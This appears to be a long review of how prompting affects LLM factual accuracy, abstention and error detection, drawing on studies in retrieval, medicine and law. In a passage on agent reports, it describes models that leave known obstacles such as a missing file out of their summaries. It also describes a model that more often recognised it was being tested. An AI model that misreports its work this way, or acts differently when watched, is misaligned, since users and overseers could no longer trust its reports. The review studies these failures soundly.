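| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 86% | 4% | 9% |
| o4-mini | 812 | 78% | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,077 | 86% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76% | 8% | 16% |

Across all 13 models, those that broke more instructions tended to give fewer correct answers (correlation −0.72). In one of the clear exceptions, GPT-4.1-mini broke many more instructions than o4-mini but answered more questions correctly, largely because o4-mini abstained so often.

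Each of the 13 models fabricated something in 3–9% of its responses, but Eliav found no fabrication. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Eliav asked for single facts about invented things, where a missing fact is easy to recognise. The business queries often required a summary of several passages, which gives a model more chances to make an unsupported inference, and the models may have had relevant knowledge to add.

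The business study also has weaknesses. Employees of Yellow.ai, a chatbot company, wrote it, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded every model, including itself. The study's definition of a correct answer requires the model to follow all instructions, which would make its measures of correctness and instruction-following overlap. But the grader can't have applied that definition strictly, because GPT-4.1-mini's 1,077 violations would then all have to fall within the 14% of its responses not marked correct, at about 13 violations each.

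### The share of search and the share of wording

The best evidence on search comes from BrowseComp-Plus, in which Chen and colleagues used 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. When they replaced BM25 with a modern dense search system and kept the models and prompt the same, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% and GPT-4.1's from 14.6% to 35.4%. Six commercial models gained 14–22 points each. Search results also depended on which model wrote the queries. With BM25, GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question and found 62% of the evidence documents, while GPT-4.1 made 10 and found 16%.

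Hart and Weeger (2026), in *RAG-NIMBF*, compared two templates for the prompt text around the documents, using 100 questions. One asked for a single sentence without reasoning and gave short examples. The other asked for a complete answer in full sentences, with reasoning where applicable. The full-sentence template raised faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, by 10–13 points on three models and hardly at all on GPT-OSS-20B. This gain doesn't show that more answers were correct. Smaller changes of wording seem to matter less. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), paraphrasing the instruction made little difference, while putting the question before the documents did more harm, though the researchers measured this on a routing component rather than on the answers.

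These experiments use different measures, so they can't divide the gain exactly between search and wording. A simple model shows how the two interact. If a share $s$ of questions comes with sufficient documents, then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a_{\text{suff}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{insuff}},$$

where $a_{\text{suff}}$ and $a_{\text{insuff}}$ are the rates of correct answers with sufficient and insufficient documents. Suppose that the search finds sufficient documents for 60% of questions and the model answers 90% of those correctly and the rest wrongly. With insufficient documents, it is right 40% of the time, wrong 40% and abstains 20%. The table compares two changes to this invented system.

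| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Search finds sufficient documents for 80% of questions | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Model obeys "answer only from the documents" | 54% | 6% | 40% |

Better search adds correct answers. The strict instruction removes most of the wrong ones, but also every correct answer that depended on the model's weights. It would remove far fewer correct answers in a collection of private records, which the weights contain no information about, than in Fasolino's test of famous facts.

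## Instructions to check an answer or admit ignorance

A developer who has no trustworthy document to supply can still tell the model to check its draft before replying, or allow it to answer "I don't know." Neither instruction adds facts to the prompt.

### Checking a draft with more questions

The best-known checking method is Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta published in 2023. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft's facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. To check the draft, the model asks itself where Clinton was born, answers Chicago, and removes her from the list.

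The method works best if the model answers each check question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. If the prompt includes the draft, the model tends to repeat the draft's mistakes.

The model uses the same weights to write the draft, the questions and the check answers. Under the limit that Zhao and colleagues derived for reasoning, nothing a model writes can add information about the truth beyond what its training and prompt supplied. A check can still help the model recall a fact it has stored, because a direct question about Clinton's birthplace may succeed where a request for a list failed. But if the weights don't contain the birthplace of some obscure state senator, the check answer is another guess, and if they contain the wrong birthplace, the check will confirm the error.

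Checking can also spoil right answers. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the drafts, $g$ the share of wrong drafts that the revision corrects, and $h$ the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. The accuracy after checking is

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,g - a\,h,$$

which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{g}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If 70% of a model's drafts are right, checking them improves accuracy only if the model corrects wrong drafts at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If 95% are right, the ratio must exceed 19. A general instruction to "double-check" is therefore riskiest on questions the model already answers well. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports that models often became less accurate when they reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback. Those models are old, but these ratios apply to any model.

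Some checking prompts also ask for sources. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) describes VeriFact-CoT, a method in which the model extracts the claims from its draft, writes a query for each, and simulates the search. The prompt tells the model to produce a verdict and a "plausible, formatted citation source" for every claim. In an example about the War of the Spanish Succession, the model cites *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for the date of a king's death without having opened it.

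The paper reports 83% accuracy on complex factual questions, compared with 72% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. However, its introduction refers to "our fabricated experimental results". Whatever that phrase means, the figures can't count as evidence that the method works. The method is also risky because, as García and colleagues acknowledge, the simulated search sometimes invents sources, and a reader who sees a citation will probably assume that the model consulted the source.

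### When an answer is worth giving

A model that can't correct an error can still avoid stating it. Whether it should depends on how serious an error would be, which most prompts don't specify. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

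If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the expected score is $4p - 3$. On average, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Guessing a birthday at random loses almost 3 points on average, whereas on an ordinary test it would gain a tiny fraction of a point.

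The threshold can reverse the ranking of two models. The table applies the rule to the SimpleQA results of OpenAI's o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong).

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
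| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The newer model scores higher at any threshold above about 4%, but at thresholds of 50% or higher, both models would have scored better by abstaining on every question. This calculation applies the penalties to answers the models had already given, and a model given the rule in its prompt might abstain more often.

Stating the rule gives the model a reason to abstain, but to follow it, the model has to distinguish answers that are 70% likely to be right from those that are 80% likely. Telling whether it knows a fact at all should be much easier, yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked for Kalai's birthday "if you know". Either it couldn't tell that it didn't know, or it could and answered anyway.

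### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a model should abstain for reasons unrelated to its memory. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion. Others have no known answer, or an answer that has changed since the model's training.

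The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what makes the question unanswerable. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. A language model judges the replies, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better, and Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

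Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary instruction-tuned models they were built from. It fell even in mathematics, where the training had improved accuracy. To create unanswerable mathematics problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, leaving a question such as "How many apples does she have left?" The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem. Their reasoning traces expressed doubt more often than their final answers.

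One of these models, s1.1, was more accurate when allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results at different effort settings. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training is responsible. If every training problem has a solution, the model is never rewarded for recognising that a problem has none. In Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage, abstention declined after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

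All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison covers only two pairs. Later training seems to have changed at least part of the pattern, since gpt-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions. But every SimpleQA question has an answer, so that result doesn't show whether the model would abstain if a question about a dog left out a weight needed to answer it.

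Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt that describes when a model should abstain. It increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly lowering precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. They doubt that the prompt improves a model's ability to reason about uncertainty, but many of these questions may not require that ability. Once prompted to look for missing information, a model can see from the question itself that the weight is missing, without judging what it knows. A question about an obscure date is harder because nothing in it shows whether the model has learned the answer.

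### Unsupported answers and needless abstentions

Telling a model to abstain can be very effective when the evidence is in the prompt. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. Ten questions came with enough context to answer them. The other forty had no relevant evidence, contradictory sources, related text that lacked the answer, or a prompt that demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question.

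Hintsanen compared telling models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient with using a software gate to withhold weakly supported answers. The table shows how often each model gave an unsupported or wrong answer.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

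With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped giving unsupported answers. Their needless abstention rate was 10%, but that was one question out of ten, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The mix of questions also favours caution, because a model that abstained on all fifty would score 80%, more than any of the three models scored without the instruction.

How well the instruction works depends on the model's ability to follow it. In another test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no context and counted every answer as unsupported, even if it was true. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62.

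The gate relies on repetition instead. It samples three replies and measures how far they agree ($A$), rewords the question and measures how similar the new reply is ($P$), and calculates what share of the reply's content words appear in the supplied context ($C$). It withholds the answer if

$$S = 1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3} > 0.55.$$

When two sources contradicted each other, the gate still let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven of the ten questions. The models picked one source and repeated its answer consistently. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which give $S = 0.54$, just under the limit.

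### A misleading document

The instruction stops working when the supplied text appears to answer the question but is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion weights. One question was who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". In the misleading version, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn gave her name as "Anne Archer", and four other passages didn't contain the answer.

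Models told to abstain if the context did not contain enough information answered at most 1% of the questions when no passage contained the answer. With the misleading passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or detail. That passage did contain enough information by Joren and colleagues' definition of "sufficient", so the models were mostly following the instruction correctly.

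Setiawan compared five approaches. The last column shows, for each approach, the share of answers a model withheld among those it got right from good documents with the plain abstention instruction.

| Approach | Answered despite a misleading document | Answered with good documents | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
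| Instruction to reason about the evidence first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Comparison of the passages with the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Comparing two answers did much more to expose the misleading documents than having the model reason first, which did little. The software asks the question again without any documents and abstains if the model confidently gives a different answer from memory. Unlike a simple request to double-check, this brings in information that the original answer ignored because the prompt had told the model to use only the context.

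That information is only as good as the model's memory, and without documents these models correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading test. So in many of the conflicts the document was right and the memory was wrong, and the system threw out about half of its correct answers. The software compared the words of the two answers, so differences in wording may have added false conflicts. When answering from memory, Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the questions in one dataset, which left almost nothing to compare.

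In the last approach, a separate language model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. This preserved more of the right answers, but it fails when the memory and the misleading passage give the same wrong answer. Larger models store more facts, so they might lose fewer right answers in such a comparison, but Setiawan didn't test any.

### Setting the threshold outside the model

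A developer can ask a model in the prompt to be more cautious, but can't easily set a particular error rate that way. Software outside the model can give each answer a confidence score and withhold answers that score below a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with training a model to abstain. It tracks coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

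Abstaining reduces risk only if it removes wrong answers more often than right ones. If the answers themselves don't change, the risk at coverage $c$ is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G,$$

where $r_0$ is the error rate before any abstention and $G$ is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 30 answers. If it chooses them at random, 12 of the 30 will be wrong, and the risk stays at 40%. If 24 of them are wrong, the risk falls to 23%.

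By this test, the instruction in Setiawan's experiment did little better than chance when the documents were good. It led the models to withhold 378 answers they would otherwise have given, and 54% of those were wrong. Without the instruction, about 43% of all their answers did not match the reference exactly.

Confidence scores can do much better. Zhang and colleagues tested one called semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, about 85% of the answers withheld based on this score were wrong. The figure was almost the same for TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. The model trained with TruthRL made fewer errors mainly because the training also made it better at answering.

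Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer accurately and used a separate score to decide when to abstain. When the score came from a probe of the model's activations, average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, though the method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Its larger advantage is that the developer can change how often the system answers by moving the score's threshold. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstention changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

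This method changes the model's weights, and its probe needs access to the model's activations, so it is not a prompting technique. A developer who can only send prompts to a commercial model could sample several answers and measure how much they agree. That would miss errors the model repeats consistently, which Hintsanen's gate also missed.

### Obstacles missing from a report

Abstention instructions require a model to judge whether it has the information to answer. In agent work, where a model carries out a task over many steps, it can also mislead the user by leaving out something it has already found. Suppose a user asks for a year's total from twelve monthly sales files, and the agent finds that the March file is missing. If it adds up the other eleven and reports the result as "the annual total", it misleads the user even though the arithmetic is correct.

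OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on "Blocker Deception", reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the increase appeared in two tests, where the models more often failed to mention problems such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

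An instruction will probably work better here than with an obscure date. The error message about the missing file is already in the text the agent has processed, so the agent only has to repeat it, not estimate its own knowledge. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in tests than in ordinary work. For obstacles like a missing file, developers don't have to rely on the instruction alone, because software can compare the errors in the agent's log with those in its report.

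## Prompting on medical and legal tasks

A wrong answer in medicine or law can harm a patient or lose a case. A needless warning wastes the time of the doctor or lawyer who has to read it. In both fields, researchers have tried examples, written steps, automatic prompt search and checking instructions, mostly with exam questions and deliberately altered documents.

### Medprompt and medical exams

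MedQA is a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In 2023, the best scores came from models trained further on medical material, such as Google's Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5%. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked whether prompting alone could get GPT-4, a general model, to do as well. With five fixed examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4%.

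Their method, Medprompt, starts with a separate collection of exam questions with known answers. GPT-4 writes an explanation and an answer for each, and software discards the explanations that lead to a wrong answer. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar questions in the collection and puts them in the prompt with their explanations. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software picks the most frequent answer. Shuffling the options offsets the model's slight bias toward certain positions, such as the first.

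Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%, cutting its wrong answers from about 237 to 125. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the examples and the voting added 2.2 points each. These gains are approximate because they depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

GPT-4 also did better with its own explanations in the examples (86.9%) than with ones written by medical experts (83.8%). To check that they hadn't fitted the prompt to the test, the researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. Average accuracy was 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest.

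Medprompt gave GPT-4 no medical information beyond any facts in the similar questions, so most of the additional right answers probably came from knowledge that GPT-4 already had but didn't use reliably. Nori and colleagues warn that exam scores don't show how useful the method would be in medical practice, and that better prompting may make the remaining fabrications harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues later found this effect with step-by-step prompts.

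A year later, several of the same researchers tested these techniques on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) report in *From Medprompt to o1* that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA with a simple prompt and no examples. Adding five examples significantly lowered its accuracy. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and telling the model to reason for longer helped more. Voting still improved results on every benchmark.

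Voting may have remained useful because it doesn't tell the model how to reason. It reduces the effect of chance on questions that the model usually gets right. If a model picks the right option in 80% of independent runs, at least three of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If it picks the right option in only 20% of runs, that figure falls to 6%, so voting can make a frequent error even more frequent.

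The researchers also tested the models on 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which took place after o1-preview's training data ended. With a simple prompt, o1-preview scored 98.2%, while GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7%. Medprompt was still useful as a cheaper option. On the 1,273 MedQA questions, GPT-4o reached about 88% with examples in the prompt for roughly \$5 and 92% with Medprompt for \$50, while o1-preview with voting reached 96% for \$500.

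### Finding errors in medical notes

The MEDEC benchmark tests whether models can check medical notes for errors. Unlike a multiple-choice exam question, which always has a right option, a note may have no error to find. The benchmark has 925 short texts based on exam questions or real hospital notes, and about half contain one medical error that annotators inserted. In one text, a patient has an overactive enzyme that points to gout, but the note gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria.

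*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing ten examples for a prompt that asks a model to find errors in medical notes. One used the same ten random examples for every note, and the other retrieved ten examples similar to the note being checked. Retrieved examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at flagging notes with errors from 71.2% to 72.9%, and its accuracy at locating the erroneous sentence from 67% to 70.4%.

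| Prompt for GPT-4.1 | Notes with errors that it flagged (of 475) | Correct notes that it flagged (of 450) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 305 | 125 | 68.1% |
| Ten fixed examples | 320 | 110 | 71.2% |
| Ten retrieved examples | 319 | 95 | 72.9% |

Retrieval improved GPT-4.1's flagging only by reducing false alarms. It didn't help the model catch more of the notes with errors. False alarms may have fallen because the retrieved examples included correct notes that resembled the one under review.

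GPT-5 flagged notes far more often. With retrieved examples, it flagged about 95% of the notes with errors but also about 48% of the correct ones. Its overall accuracy was 74.1%, only slightly higher than GPT-4.1's, but the two models would be useful for very different purposes.

A prompt can correct this kind of bias. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used GEPA, the automatic prompt search that revises instructions based on a model's failures. GEPA raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.9% to 78.5%. It also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers, from 57.8% to 69.0%. Two doctors who had reviewed MEDEC notes for an earlier study scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

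The best prompt for GPT-5 mostly tells the model to flag less by being conservative, accepting reasonable variations in practice, and correcting only statements that are clearly wrong. The original prompt gave almost no guidance on how wrong a statement had to be before the model should flag it, and Qwen3-32B flagged 76% of the correct exam-based texts when given that prompt. After the prompt search, both models raised far fewer false alarms but missed slightly more errors.

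The new prompt also contains some medical facts, such as the usual cause of a certain heart infection, so the gain doesn't come only from a change of threshold. GEPA's search used only exam-based texts, but GPT-5 improved by about 15 points on the real hospital notes, compared with 10 on new exam-based texts. The two smallest Qwen models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, didn't improve overall.

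The right threshold depends on how common errors are, and they are unusually common in MEDEC. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 notes contain an error. At the rates GPT-4.1 had with retrieved examples, it would flag about 34 of those 50 and about 200 of the 950 correct notes, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. A hospital would therefore have to tune the prompt again on its own notes and decide how many false alarms its doctors can review for each error caught.

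### A claim about architecture

Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about prompting. They asked GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash questions on 48 health topics and compared the answers with pages from public health bodies and the Mayo Clinic. One measure was entity F1, which compares the medical terms in the answer with those in the reference text. If $P$ is the share of the answer's terms that match the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's terms that the answer includes, then

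$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The average was 6.2%. When the prompt included the reference text, scores rose only to 7.8–9.3%. The researchers conclude that the models' architecture prevents them from handling medical terms precisely, and that prompting can't overcome this.

The result with the reference text suggests a problem with the measure more than with the models. Models can easily copy terms from a short passage, and in Eliav's tests they recalled almost every fact from much longer texts. A measure that still scores answers below 10% when the correct text is in the prompt is probably failing to recognise correct content.

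The scoring could fail in several ways. The software doesn't match synonyms, so "myocardial infarction" earns no credit if the reference answer uses "heart attack". In a validation test, it found only 78 of 127 key terms that people had identified. It also picks up many less important terms, which lowers the score of an answer that is worded differently. The prompt asked for concise answers for a general audience and the software capped them at 300 tokens, although the reference answers averaged 287 words. GPT-4's definition of high blood pressure, which the researchers accept as correct in general terms, scored 3%.

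An answer can be true and still leave out a dose or a warning that a patient needs, so Sakib and colleagues had good reason to look beyond general similarity. But no clinician graded the answers, and none of the experiments varied the architecture. Some of the reported gains also don't match the scores. The researchers report a 27.5% rise in GPT-4's overall score, but the increase from 0.271 to 0.307 is 13%, and they report an 11% gain for Gemini where the score fell from 0.340 to 0.335. They also found that explicitly asking for medical terms lowered the overall scores of GPT-4 and Claude and raised Gemini's, but it is unclear from this measure whether any answers became less true.

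### Checking legal citations

In 2023, a New York judge penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Searching a case database can catch invented citations, but it's harder to catch a citation to a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models can tell if a legal citation supports the text that cites it. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and replaced either the whole case or just the page number. A model then received the paragraph containing the citation, along with the text of the cited case or page, and judged whether that text supported the paragraph. Fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

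One opinion quoted a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". The altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed an invented sentence to the page. For about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 made a similar claim that the page "expressly states" the point.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, with instructions to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, to check that this page supports the specific claim, and not to accept a matching topic as support. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. With this prompt, the models caught more wrong pages, by 9.7–27.8 points in court opinions and 6.5–35.5 points in briefs. They also rejected more valid citations, by 1.0–24.5 points in opinions and 1.7–24.7 points in briefs. The table shows results for five of the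 models on court opinions, with the standard prompt first.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% → 82.6% | 43.7% → 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |

If an opinion had 200 citations, ten of them to the wrong page, the stricter prompt would make GPT-5.4 catch about one more error and raise 12 more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch one or two more errors and raise two more false alarms, but it would still miss almost half of the ten errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch two more errors and raise 47 more false alarms, which could easily take longer to review than checking the citations by hand.

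Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to reject citations in general, but no better at telling good ones from bad. That may be slightly too harsh, because in court opinions, errors caught rose more than false alarms for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a lower threshold for rejecting citations can produce that pattern on its own.

Turning on high reasoning effort, by contrast, improved GPT-5.4's judgement itself. With the standard prompt, it raised the share of wrong pages the model caught in opinions from 48.5% to 59.8% and lowered its false alarms from 15.6% to 13.1%.

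Three legal analysts agreed with this test's labels 84–88% of the time on a small sample, so some altered citations may still have supported the claim, and some original ones may not have. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage with a quotation, which was a common failure, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. Ordinary text search could catch most of those cases and is simpler than a prompt, although it would need to allow for altered punctuation and omitted words.

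### Contracts and commercial research tools

Lawyers also search long contracts for particular clauses, such as an expiry date. Klem and Al (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, tried this with Qwen-2 7B, a small open model, on 510 American contracts with 41 questions each. Their software cut each contract into pieces, asked the model every question about every piece, and selected the most likely answer. They compared a basic prompt with a longer one that rephrased the question, asked for an exact quotation, and twice told the model to reply "Does not exist" if the information was missing. They also tested adding overlapping pieces, so that no clause was split between two.

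| Prompt | Separate pieces only | With overlapping pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 32.4% | 26.8% |
| Longer | 36.1% | 51.9% |

The longer prompt added less than 4 points when the pieces were separate but 25 when they overlapped. Overlapping produces more pieces, which gives a model more chances to find the clause but also more chances to offer a wrong passage from a piece that doesn't contain it. The basic prompt apparently did too little to prevent these wrong answers.

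These scores come from automatic measures that Klem and Al found too crude for short answers. To compare Qwen-2 with DeBERTa, an older model trained on this task, they judged the answers about 102 contracts by hand. Qwen-2 gave 250 more correct answers, an average improvement of about 9% per question. Only 34 of those 250 identified a clause that was in the contract. The other 216 correctly stated that the contract had no such clause, which is useful to a lawyer but means that the improvement was mostly in abstention.

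Commercial legal research tools combine a language model with a search of real cases, and some vendors advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them. The paper counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so these rates include the kind of error in Verma's test. GPT-4 without legal search did worse. The products have changed since 2024, so those rates may no longer apply, but they show that access to real cases didn't by itself make the answers reliable.

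### When patients write the prompts

In all of these tests, researchers wrote the prompts and supplied all the relevant information. Members of the public may not know which symptoms matter, and their messages can include false claims about drugs that a model may accept.

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, measured the difference in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations and had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a GP. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used any source they liked, often a search engine.

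| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The drop of about 60 points in naming conditions is several times larger than the 9 points Medprompt added to GPT-4's exam score.

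The users' prompts explain part of the loss. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and small differences in wording could change the advice they received. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Better prompts would not have recovered all of the loss, because the models' replies often included a relevant condition that the participant then left out of the final answer.

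Medprompt could not have helped these participants much, since it needs a complete question and a list of options to vote on. A developer could use the system prompt to make the model ask about missing symptoms before it gives advice. Testing this approach would require real users, because Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real users would do. The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions without being told to.

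## Instructions to be brief

A developer who makes a medical chatbot ask about missing symptoms may also tell it to keep its replies short. Short replies cost less, arrive sooner and are easier to read on a phone. But a length limit could lower accuracy. A model that answers at once has fewer tokens in which to compute, which matters for problems with several steps, and it may leave out a correction that the question needs.

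Suppose a student asks, "In what year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" and adds "Reply with the year only." The model can comply with "1921", which is the right year, but the student will go on believing that the prize was for relativity. With room for a sentence, the model can say that Einstein received the 1921 physics prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. Even a ten-word limit, unlike a demand for the year alone, would leave room for a correction such as "1921, but not for relativity".

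### The Phare benchmark

Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, measured the effect of short answers with *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in English, French and Spanish. The company tested 17 non-reasoning models on serious questions based on stories from satirical websites and ironic forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model answered that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a secret agreement.

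The public part of this test has 876 samples. In 430 of them, the model received neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", or none. In the other 446, the system prompt asked for a brief or concise answer, or one "in a few words". The researchers used four versions of each kind so that the result wouldn't depend on one wording. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote, and their verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 95% of 99 replies.

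A reply passes if it doesn't present the satirical story as fact, so a model can pass by saying it knows of no such event. If the question is reasonable and only the satirical answer is false, any other answer passes, even a wrong one. The score therefore measures resistance to misinformation, which is narrower than accuracy.

The instructions to be brief significantly lowered this score for 11 of the 17 models. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) puts the largest drop at 20% and charts the models' scores. According to PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*, the chart shows Gemini 1.5 Pro falling from 84% with neutral instructions to 64% with instructions to be brief, and GPT-4o falling from 74% to 63%. Gemini's failure rate therefore more than doubled, from 16% to 36%. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B,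 showed no significant change.

Dora suggests that models under a length limit don't have room to point out a false premise, explain the error and give the right information. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because "No country has such a plan" is short and would have passed. Dora also suggests that a model may avoid rejecting the question because that would seem unhelpful. This second explanation fits the scoring better. A model may treat "in a few words" as a request for a name and supply one.

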